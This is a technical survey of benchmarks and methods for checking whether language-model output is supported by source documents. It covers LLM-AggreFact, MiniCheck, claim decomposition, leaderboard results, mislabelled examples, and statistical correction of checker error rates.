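*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact in 2024. The dataset tests checkers mainly on sentences that language models wrote while summarising a text or answering a question, rather than on claims that people invented. People then labelled each sentence by comparing it with a source.

The collection leaves out HaluEval and SummEdits, which contain errors that models were prompted to make. It also leaves out the biographies used to develop FActScore, because their annotators could consult articles that a checker wouldn't receive. The only human-written claims in the collection are from WiCE, which pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite.

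### Where the sources come from

Four of the ten original datasets contain model-written summaries of news articles (from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum collections), interviews and city council meetings. In others, a system searched for documents and then wrote an answer from them. ClaimVerify, for example, has answers from four generative search engines. In the rest, a model answered before the search for supporting documents. ExpertQA, which has questions from experts in 32 fields, contains both kinds of answer.

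The table describes the test sets, with average lengths roughly in words.

| Dataset | Source | Claims | Source length | Claim length | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Given in advance | 558 | 563 | 58 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | Given in advance | 558 | 370 | 25 | 49% |
| TofuEval, interviews | Given in advance | 726 | 922 | 21 | 24% |
| TofuEval, meetings | Given in advance | 772 | 915 | 22 | 19% |
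| ClaimVerify | Retrieved before writing | 1,088 | 1,841 | 22 | 27% |
| LFQA | Retrieved before writing | 1,911 | 380 | 25 | 41% |
| ExpertQA | Retrieved before or after | 3,702 | 506 | 29 | 20% |
| REVEAL | Retrieved afterwards | 1,710 | 103 | 11 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Retrieved afterwards | 1,566 | 100 | 13 | 76% |
| WiCE | Cited in Wikipedia | 358 | 1,683 | 28 | 69% |

An unsupported sentence in REVEAL or FactCheck-GPT isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the model was never given the source. The search may have found the wrong page. LFQA has a similar problem, since some of its answers come from models that were given randomly chosen documents. The percentages in the last column are therefore poor estimates of how often models misreport a document they were given.

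Several of the datasets originally had a label for partial support. LLM-AggreFact counts partially supported sentences as unsupported, so a sentence with one detail missing from the source gets the same label as one that is completely invented.

LLM-AggreFact's maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). It has 16,371 test claims, more than the other ten combined, and only 8% are unsupported. The overall score is the average of the balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets, so RAGTruth counts no more than any other dataset. Some claims therefore affect the score far more than others. Misjudging one of AggreFact-CNN's 57 unsupported claims lowers the overall score by 0.08 points, while misjudging a supported RAGTruth claim lowers it by 0.0003.

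### One document has to support the whole sentence

Suppose a sentence c comes with documents D₁ to Dₙ. The checker M compares the sentence with each document separately and returns 1 if that document supports all of it, and 0 otherwise. The verdict is the highest of these results:

verdict(c) = max { M(D₁, c), …, M(Dₙ, c) }

A sentence counts as supported if one document supports it, even if another contradicts it. By this rule, the SciFact claim about treating coronaviruses with lopinavir/ritonavir would count as supported, because one of the two abstracts supports it. The rule also gives the checker more chances to accept an unsupported sentence. If it wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported sentences on each comparison, and its errors are independent, it will accept 23% of those it compares with five documents.

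An example in *MiniCheck* shows how much a single sentence can contain. In an interview, a speaker named Lin predicts that airlines will blame weather and labour problems as things they can't control. Another, Trippler, replies: "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A model summarised this by writing that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control but that experts disagree. The summary contains four atomic facts:

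| Atomic fact | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Some airlines say weather is beyond their control | Yes |
| Some airlines say labour problems are beyond their control | Yes |
| Experts disagree about weather | No |
| Experts disagree about labour problems | Yes |

Trippler accepts the excuse about weather, so the third fact, and therefore the whole sentence, is unsupported. To notice this, a checker has to connect Trippler's short reply with what Lin said earlier. Almost every word of the summary has a counterpart in the interview, so a checker that looks for similar wording would probably accept the summary.

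The procedure assumes that a checker can judge each sentence without the ones before it, which is doubtful when a sentence begins with "He". To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite sentences from seven of the datasets so that each made sense alone. The rewriting changed between 11% (in REVEAL) and 57% (in LFQA) of the sentences, but GPT-4's average score as a checker stayed at 75.3% and the MiniCheck models did slightly worse. The rewriting probably didn't help because the document is already about the right person, so the checker can guess who "he" is. That guess would be less reliable with a document about several people, and searching for documents requires the name in any case.

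The other assumption, that a single document can support the whole sentence, held in all the datasets the researchers studied. For ExpertQA, this is partly because annotators judged each sentence against all its documents joined together. LLM-AggreFact therefore doesn't test whether a checker can combine facts from separate articles, as HoVer was built to do. A checker could do well on LLM-AggreFact and still reject a correct sentence that draws on two reports.

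### Checkers trained on FEVER and other entailment data

Checkers trained on existing entailment and verification datasets did much worse on these sentences than GPT-4 did. The table gives their average balanced accuracy on the ten original datasets, first with the threshold fixed at the middle of each checker's score range and then with a threshold tuned for each dataset.

| Checker | Training examples | Fixed threshold | Tuned threshold |
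|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 1,697,000 | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| SummaC-CV | 381,000 | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 371,000 | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| AlignScore | 4,700,000 | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 35,000 | 74.7% | 75.1% |

The two SummaC checkers use an entailment model trained partly on VitaminC. T5-NLI-Mixed, which has 11 billion parameters, was trained on a mixture of entailment datasets. AlignScore was trained on a wider mixture that includes fact verification and question answering.

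Part of the shortfall comes from using the same threshold for every dataset. SummaC-CV scores nine points higher with a threshold chosen to suit each dataset, so it ranks sentences better than its fixed-threshold score suggests. But choosing a threshold requires labelled examples, which a user with a new kind of document usually doesn't have.

T5-NLI-Mixed hardly benefits from a better threshold, and its problem seems to be the kind of text it has to check. On REVEAL, where both claims and sources are short, it scores 87.2%, almost the same as GPT-4's 87.8%. On XSum summaries it scores 52.3%, barely better than guessing. But length can't explain everything, because T5-NLI-Mixed trails GPT-4 by 11 points on FactCheck-GPT, where the texts are just as short. *MiniCheck* attributes the weakness of such checkers to training data that rarely requires them to check every fact in a sentence or combine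 information from several sentences of the source.

How a checker reads a long source also matters, as a June 2026 experiment shows. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested small checkers that run on a laptop, using HaluEval's answers, dialogue replies and summaries. One checker, a 184-million-parameter model trained on FEVER, MNLI and Adversarial NLI, initially read only the first 800 characters of each source, while the typical document in the summary task has about 3,500.

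| Task | Source text per comparison | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | First 800 characters | 0.795 |
| Dialogue | First 800 characters | 0.713 |
| Summaries | First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| Summaries | First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| Summaries | First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Summaries | All of it, in chunks of 800 characters | 0.683 |

A score of 0.567 is close to chance. Giving the model more text helped up to a point, but 3,200 characters exceeded the length it was configured for. The best method, like SummaC, compared every sentence of the summary with every chunk of the source. It closed about half the gap between summaries and question answering without further training, but needed about twenty times as many comparisons.

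The question-answering score is a doubtful guide to how well FEVER training transfers. A program that only measured word overlap, and treated high overlap as a sign of hallucination, scored higher, at 0.817. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, which tended to reuse more of the source's words than the correct answers did. A real summary that closely follows its source is more likely to be faithful than unfaithful, so a checker that learned this pattern would tend to misjudge such summaries.

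### How MiniCheck's training data were made

MiniCheck used GPT-4 to produce training examples that a checker can't label correctly by matching words. Each of its two methods produced about 7,000 examples.

One method starts with a claim and generates documents to fit it. For example, the claim might be that a migrant caravan was staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, one of which is that the stadium holds 3,000.
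2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only in combination. Here, one says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and the other that a renovation doubled its capacity.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences but doesn't state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each leaving out one sentence. Without the renovation, nothing in the text shows that the capacity is 3,000, so the claim is unsupported.

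The last step often failed. In 53% of cases the shortened document still supported the claim according to GPT-4, and the researchers discarded it.

The other method starts from real news articles, so that checkers also learn from text that people wrote. The researchers divided each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarised each part in one sentence. They deleted the sentences in each part one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judged whether the remaining text still supported every fact in the summary. They also compared each summary with the article's other two parts, which often mention the same events without giving all the details.

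Both methods pair the same claim with texts that support it and texts that don't, so the claim's wording alone doesn't reveal the label. This is also true of VitaminC, but its edits usually change a fact, while these methods remove part of the support for the claim. Missing support is closer to the problem of checking a summary to which a model has added a plausible detail.

The construction steps were important. When the researchers just asked GPT-4 to write supporting and non-supporting texts, checkers trained on them didn't learn to combine sentences, and one did worse than chance on examples made by the full method. The labels still contained errors. In a check of 80 examples, about a fifth of the labels differed from those that three people had settled on together.

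The best model, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters and was trained on these 14,000 examples plus 21,000 from Adversarial NLI. Removing the new examples lowered its score from 74.7% to 59.9% with a fixed threshold, but only from 75.1% to 69.1% with tuned thresholds. More than half of the 15-point gain therefore came from outputs that better suit a fixed threshold, and about six points came from telling supported sentences from unsupported ones more accurately.

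In 2024, MiniCheck-FT5 matched the best general models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 75.3% and 74.1%. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4. MiniCheck-FT5 took about 18 minutes on one of the researchers' own GPUs, which would have cost $0.24 at cloud prices. Some gaps on individual datasets were large, with GPT-4 eight points better on WiCE and MiniCheck-FT5 seven points better on ClaimVerify. A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, was trained on examples written by Llama 3.1 405B and led the first public leaderboard.

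### Splitting sentences before checking

Checking the airline summary seems to require examining each of its four facts separately. *MiniCheck* tested this approach by splitting sentences into atomic facts and accepting a sentence only if the checker accepted every fact.

| Checker | Whole claim | Split into facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% |
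| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% |

Splitting sentences into separate facts gave no consistent benefit and doubled GPT-4's cost to $212, so the researchers advised against it. Splitting also lets mistakes accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it will reject 19% of supported sentences that contain four facts.

AggreFact-CNN is a clear exception to the averages. Splitting raised AlignScore from 52.4% to 65.6% and GPT-4 from 66.7% to 70.1% on that dataset. Its claims are whole summaries averaging 58 words, so a single error is easy to overlook. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for splitting because correct text around an error hides it. Its splitter has to copy the original wording so that it doesn't correct the error the checker should find.

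In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had people mark the evidence for each one. Splitting helped a language model judge the rumours when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When each came with all the evidence for the whole rumour, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse. MiniCheck's test resembles the second case because the checker searched the same full document for every fact.

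The same benefit would be hard to get in practice. The model received the passages that annotators had marked as justifying their labels, whereas an automatic search would sometimes pick the wrong passage.

The rule for combining the verdicts also affects the result. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split text for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, requires every part of a sentence to pass. It accepts a longer response if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5. If three facts score 0.9 and a fourth scores 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.6 and the response passes. This rule could therefore approve the airline summary despite its false statement about weather.

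### InFi-Check: identifying the type of error

A writer can't tell what to fix from a verdict of "unsupported" alone. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a checker that also quotes the evidence, names the type of error, explains it and proposes a correction. It distinguishes six types: a wrong action or relation, a wrong name, a wrong circumstance such as a time or place, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, a reversed link between events, and a detail that the source doesn't contain.

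To get examples with known errors, the researchers had language models write faithful summaries of news and encyclopedia articles and then insert one error at a time. For instance, a forecast that a company would grow becomes a statement that it grew. They made 15,660 training examples this way, along with a test set of 519 that people verified. LLM-AggreFact had excluded planted errors like these, but planting them provides labels that would be expensive to collect from real errors.

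The table compares results on this test set with results on two tests that use existing datasets. FRANK contains real errors made by summarisation models. The last column covers six of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. For the general models, the first two columns give the better result from two prompts.

| Checker | InFi-Check's own test (balanced accuracy over error types) | FRANK (balanced accuracy, two labels) | Six datasets (macro F1) |
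|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 70.2% | 72.5 |
| The same model after InFi-Check training | 92.3% | 77.2% | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 74.8% | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 76.5% | 85.9 |

The trained model beats GPT-5 by 43 points on the planted errors but by less than one on FRANK, and GPT-5 is ahead on the six datasets. Most of the trained model's advantage on the planted errors probably comes from learning what they look like and where the boundaries between the types lie. GPT-5 recognised only 41% of the error-free summaries as error-free, possibly because it applied a stricter standard than the annotators did. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with errors written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and their checkers still scored about 81%. This rules out dependence on one model's style, but the new errors followed the same recipes as the training data.

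The training did improve Qwen3-8B by 11 points on the six datasets, putting it two points ahead of MiniCheck. Planted errors can therefore help train a small checker even when they make an unreliable test.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

The systems now at the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard are "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) list the six highest average scores as of 15 November. Their own system, which they sell, combines two decision models with a general language model.

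| System | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (its developers' result) | 79.5% | 76.5% | 81.9% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 85.8% | 59.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 87.1% | 60.6% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 83.9% | 59.9% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 63.9% | 82.7% | 60.2% |
| nimble-v4 | 77.8% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 60.1% |

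The order within this group is unreliable because the scores are so close. Hobbs and Hinson give a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5% for their system, which overlaps with the interval of 77.6% to 79.6% that *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives for Jev. Correcting mistaken labels could also change the order.

GauntletScore ranks first only because of AggreFact-CNN, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Without that dataset, nimble-v4-max would lead by 0.8 points. GauntletScore checks the parts of a claim separately, which helped it find single wrong details in the long CNN summaries but made it reject more supported claims on WiCE. It accepted only 71% of the supported claims there, while one of its own decision models accepted 88% when it judged each claim as a whole.

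Progress since 2024 has been uneven. On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, three points more than GPT-4. It is seven to eight points better on WiCE and ClaimVerify but only about one point better on AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA. Every leading system scores about 60% on ExpertQA, so the low scores may be due to the dataset as much as to the checkers.

The public development set also makes it hard to compare systems fairly. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports 78.1% for a model with only 1 billion parameters that writes a short explanation before its verdict. The model was trained on 24,100 examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set, so its training data covered the style of all the datasets, whereas MiniCheck's did not. The same training without explanations gave only 57.5%. Rao and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential, but the MiniCheck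 models scored far above 57.5% with fewer parameters and no written reasoning, so the version without explanations may just have trained badly.

They also found that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0% on SciFact, no better than guessing, while their model scored 64.7%. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since the version of their model without explanations scored 21.7%, far below chance. Even so, a model with a high average on LLM-AggreFact may do poorly on scientific text.

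The absence of general language models from the top six doesn't show that they are worse checkers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the development set. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both scores are lower than those on the leaderboard, partly because the sample has only 45 claims from each dataset. GPT-6 Astra also ran at low effort and mostly answered without reasoning first. More effort raised its score by only 0.3 points, although the prompt still asked for only a verdict.

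The price difference resembles the one from 2024, with Jev costing about 5 cents per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra $8.93. But the two models made different mistakes. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern in a larger sample. Their two decision models caught about 67% of unsupported claims and accepted 89% of supported ones, while the general model caught 80% and accepted 80%. Someone trying to keep invented details out of a medical summary would have good reason to pay for the stricter checker, even though the two kinds of model score about equally on the leaderboard's measure.

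## Wrong labels and misleading scores in fact-checking benchmarks

Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. They found 117 wrong labels and another 159 examples whose labels were debatable. Eleven of the datasets make up LLM-AggreFact, and the others are SciFact, HoVer and CoverBench, which has claims about tables and other complicated sources.

### How models chose the examples for people to check

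Reading all the examples, at about four minutes per example, would have taken each reviewer more than 100 hours, so Seo and colleagues used language models to pick out the doubtful cases.

1. A language model removed claims too vague to check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", and a second filter removed claims that copied their source almost word for word. The researchers kept equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.
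2. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each claim and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the examples, at least one verdict differed from the dataset's label.
3. GPT-4o-mini assessed the explanations for those examples. It checked whether they covered the whole claim, fitted the verdict and contained only sound steps. Explanations for 344 examples passed all three checks.
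4. Two of the paper's authors reviewed each of the 344. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

In 117 cases, both reviewers accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable, so the dataset's label was counted as wrong. In another 68 they agreed that the model had made a mistake, and they classed the remaining 159 as ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples left a set of 1,590, called ClearFacts. The ambiguous examples form a separate set, GrayFacts.

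*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had already used models to find label errors in samples from four of the datasets in *TRUE*, including VitaminC.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted GrayFacts by the main reason for doubt. About 2% of the examples fitted none of the four kinds below.

| Kind | Share | What the source says | What the claim says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | A fashion photographer called Richardson takes provocative pictures | Terry Richardson is known for provocative pictures |
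| Linguistic | 30% | A betting company said its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologised |
| Knowledge | 20% | The Araona language has the sound written ɲ in phonetic script | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10% | American men weigh 197.9 pounds on average | They weigh around 198 pounds |

The Araona claim raises the same problem as the *Lord of the Rings* example from Rashkin and colleagues. The numerical example hardly seems ambiguous, since "around 198" is a normal way to round 197.9. An example needed only one debatable point to be included in GrayFacts, so the set probably mixes claims that nobody could settle with claims that most readers would judge the same way.

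### Whether the models biased the result

If all four models agreed with a wrong label, no person saw the example, so the procedure could not find the error. Roughly half of the disputed examples also kept their original labels because GPT-4o-mini rejected the explanations for them. The true number of wrong labels among the 1,749 is therefore probably higher than 117.

The original datasets don't necessarily have an even higher error rate. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous examples to those datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data. Rebalancing affects the error rate because most of the wrong labels they found were supported claims marked "unsupported". The number of supported claims rose by more than 20 even though the researchers had removed ambiguous ones, so at least 70 of the 117 corrections must have changed "unsupported"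 to "supported". In the CNN/DailyMail summaries, only 21 of the original 47 unsupported examples remained. Unsupported claims are much rarer in the full version of that dataset, so errors of this kind would affect a smaller share of it.

The prompt may explain part of the pattern. It allowed the four models to count a claim as supported if the source "strongly implied" it without stating it explicitly. Models following this instruction would mostly flag labels as too strict. A prompt that required explicit support might have revealed different errors.

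The reviewers weren't independent of the models either. They read a model's argument before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations for items missing from a catalogue, acknowledges a similar weakness. Its labelling form showed annotators the model's verdict, which would have biased their answers towards it.

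The two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in the first round. Seo and colleagues consider the other 47.6% potentially ambiguous, but in 106 cases the reviewers gave opposite answers about the model's reasoning although neither saw anything debatable. In those cases, at least one reviewer had probably missed something or applied a different standard. The team went back over these cases and others before settling the final categories, so the 52.4% doesn't measure agreement on the final labels.

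It is also not an estimate for ordinary examples, because the models had selected unusually difficult ones. But it shows that one careful reader's label is weak evidence on a disputed claim. Another pair of reviewers might have divided the 344 examples quite differently between "mislabelled" and "ambiguous".

### How the rankings changed

The table gives macro F1 for five of the nine checkers that Seo and colleagues ranked. MiniCheck here is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

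| Checker | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth because the other models' scores rose more with the new labels. Its own score rose by 8 points, and o1's by almost 13.

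When scored against the original labels, models do far worse than a coin toss on GrayFacts. The selection procedure explains this better than Seo and colleagues' suggestion that the datasets treat ambiguous cases in different ways. An example could enter GrayFacts only if a model had produced a persuasive argument against its label, and similar models then produced the same argument and were marked wrong. Different treatment of ambiguous cases would make the labels inconsistent, but it wouldn't make strong models wrong nearly every time.

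MiniCheck did best on GrayFacts partly because it was stricter. It labeled 56% of the claims as supported, compared with about 86% for o1. Much of its original advantage probably came from examples with strict labels that reviewers later disagreed with or considered debatable. Someone who wants a checker to reject anything not stated outright has less reason to prefer the new ranking.

The researchers excluded the four models that had selected the examples from the ranking, but they kept related models such as o1, which comes from the same company as two of the four. Similar behavior could have helped o1, but it is less likely to explain the whole change, since the Qwen model also overtook MiniCheck and none of the four was a Qwen model.

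Prompts mattered about as much as some of these differences. Adding nine worked examples raised o1's score on ClearFacts to 88.7 and GPT-4o's from 83.3 to 87.3. The examples also made most of the general models stricter on GrayFacts.

### Equal scores, different errors

Even with corrected labels, two checkers with the same score wouldn't be interchangeable. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five checkers on the 14 datasets in the development set of LLM-AggreFact, counting RAGTruth as four. They treated the human labels as correct, so some of the checker errors they report may be label errors.

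GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, but often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia found that on five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one checker were flagged by both. If each checker flagged 100 claims, this would mean that they had fewer than 67 in common. A developer who used only one of these checkers to study a generator's mistakes could misjudge what was going wrong.

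GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B differed in strictness, as Jev and GPT-6 Astra did. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% of supported claims and rejected 67% of unsupported ones.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported. The table shows how two checkers with reversed rates would perform.

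| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 68% | 53% |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 53% | 68% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged (of 900) | 288 | 423 |
| Unsupported claims flagged (of 100) | 53 | 68 |
| Reported share unsupported | 34.1% | 49.1% |

Both checkers greatly overestimate the generator's error rate, and their estimates differ by 15 percentage points. Most flagged claims are false alarms because supported claims are nine times as common as unsupported ones.

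### Misjudged generators

Godbole and Jia found errors of this size in real data. The next table covers one generator's summaries of interviews in TofuEval. Human annotators found that 19.2% of the sentences in these summaries were unsupported and 49.0% of the summaries contained at least one.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy on this dataset | Sentences reported unsupported | Summaries reported to contain an error |
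|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, but one flags errors in a fifth of the summaries and the other in nearly four fifths. The gap is wider for whole summaries than for single sentences because one flagged sentence is enough to fail a summary.

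A checker's error also varied by generator. In RAGTruth's answers to search questions, annotators marked 0.6% of GPT-4's sentences and 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's as unsupported, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B marked 4.3% and 26.2%. It ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference between them as 22 percentage points instead of 3.

Godbole and Jia measured ranking errors by testing whether each pair of generators had significantly different error rates, first by the human labels and then by each checker. On the eight datasets with at least six generators, GPT-4 Turbo gave the wrong result for 26% of pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B for 20%. In nearly all of these cases, the checker either missed a significant difference or showed one that was absent from the human labels. Godbole and Jia report no complete reversals, in which the significantly worse generator appears significantly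 better, but their detailed results include one for MiniCheck-RoBERTa. A checker's ranking is therefore more trustworthy when the generators' error rates are far apart, but developers often want to compare similar models.

### Paraphrases and distant evidence

The checkers did worse when unsupported claims shared much of the source's wording or supported claims shared little of it. Godbole and Jia measured the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appeared in the source. When this share was high, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers, and when it was low, they often rejected supported claims. A generator could improve its score by copying from the source, even if readers would prefer a summary in new words.

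This comparison doesn't prove that the checkers were counting matching words, because a heavily paraphrased claim may also require more inference, which would make it harder for any reader to check.

The evidence about distant passages is stronger because it comes from a direct experiment. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B once on whole documents and once on pieces of about 500 words, where the checker accepted a claim only if at least one piece supported it on its own. For the longer documents in WiCE, splitting reduced the share of supported claims it accepted from 84% to 63%, and raised the share of unsupported claims it rejected from 87% to 91%. The losses were concentrated among claims whose words came from more than one piece. Checkers with a short reading limit must divide documents this way, so they will penalise a generator for correctly combining facts from different parts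 of a report.

### Correcting an error rate

If we know how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, we can work backwards from the reported error rate to the true one. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims and f the share that the checker flags. Let a be the share of supported claims it accepts and r the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The flagged claims are the unsupported ones it catches plus the supported ones it wrongly rejects:

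f = u × r + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

Collecting the terms that contain u gives

f = (1 − a) + u × (a + r − 1)

and therefore

u = (f + a − 1) / (a + r − 1)

For checker A, this is (0.341 + 0.68 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.53 − 1), or 0.021 / 0.21, which is 10%. Checker B also gives 0.021 / 0.21, so the correction removes their disagreement.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows when the uncorrected figure is too high or too low. In the notation used here, the uncorrected figure is right only if u equals (1 − a) / (2 − a − r), which is 41% for checker A. Checker A therefore overstates the errors of any generator whose u is below 41% and understates them when u is above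 41%.

### When the correction fails

The formula is undefined when a + r = 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states this condition in its derivation. A checker with those rates flags the same share of supported and unsupported claims, so its reports contain no information about the generator.

The correction becomes unreliable well before that point. The denominator is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which is only 0.21 for checker A, so dividing by it magnifies every error nearly fivefold. If we believe checker A accepts 70% of supported claims when it actually accepts 68%, the corrected error rate becomes 17.8% instead of 10%. If we believe it accepts 66%, the corrected error rate becomes 0.5%. Measuring the acceptance rate to within 2 points would take about 2,000 labelled supported claims, and with that much labelling people could estimate the generator's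 error rate directly.

Better checkers need fewer labelled examples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 30% of a very large set of answers, about 200 labelled examples give a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide.

Having enough labels in total doesn't help if nearly all of them are of one kind. The study of recommendations had only three labelled examples of the rarer kind for its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected error rates came out below zero. Godbole and Jia had the same problem when they estimated Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rates from one generator's news summaries and used them to correct the results for the other five generators. The last two columns show the average distance from the true error rate, in percentage points.

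| Generator used to estimate the checker's rates | Its true error rate | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 4.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 4.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.8% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.6% | 3.5 | 1.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo made so few errors that the researchers couldn't tell how often the checker caught them, so they advise against using the best generator to measure this. Moving the checker's threshold until it reported the right error rate for the labelled generator worked more consistently. On average, this reduced the error in the estimates for the other generators on all four parts of RAGTruth. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead made the estimates worse on all four.

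The correction also assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates for every generator. In ExpertQA, annotators found error rates of 22.1% in answers that GPT-4 wrote before a search for sources and 20.3% in answers that it wrote from retrieved documents. With GPT-4 Turbo as the checker, the rates were 52.8% and 9.8%, respectively. No single pair of values for a and r corrects both figures to about 21%.

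Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's errors can reverse a comparison between two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both results with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was then too wide to show which model was better.

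Fiedler had more success with a method that starts from human labels for each model:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

The value of λ depends on how useful the judge is. With a poor judge, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. The test questions had known answers and no source document, but the arithmetic is the same when a checker compares claims with a source.

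All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators have marked supported claims as unsupported, as Seo and colleagues often found, the estimates of a and r will be wrong too.

### Labels that depend on the date and the permitted sources

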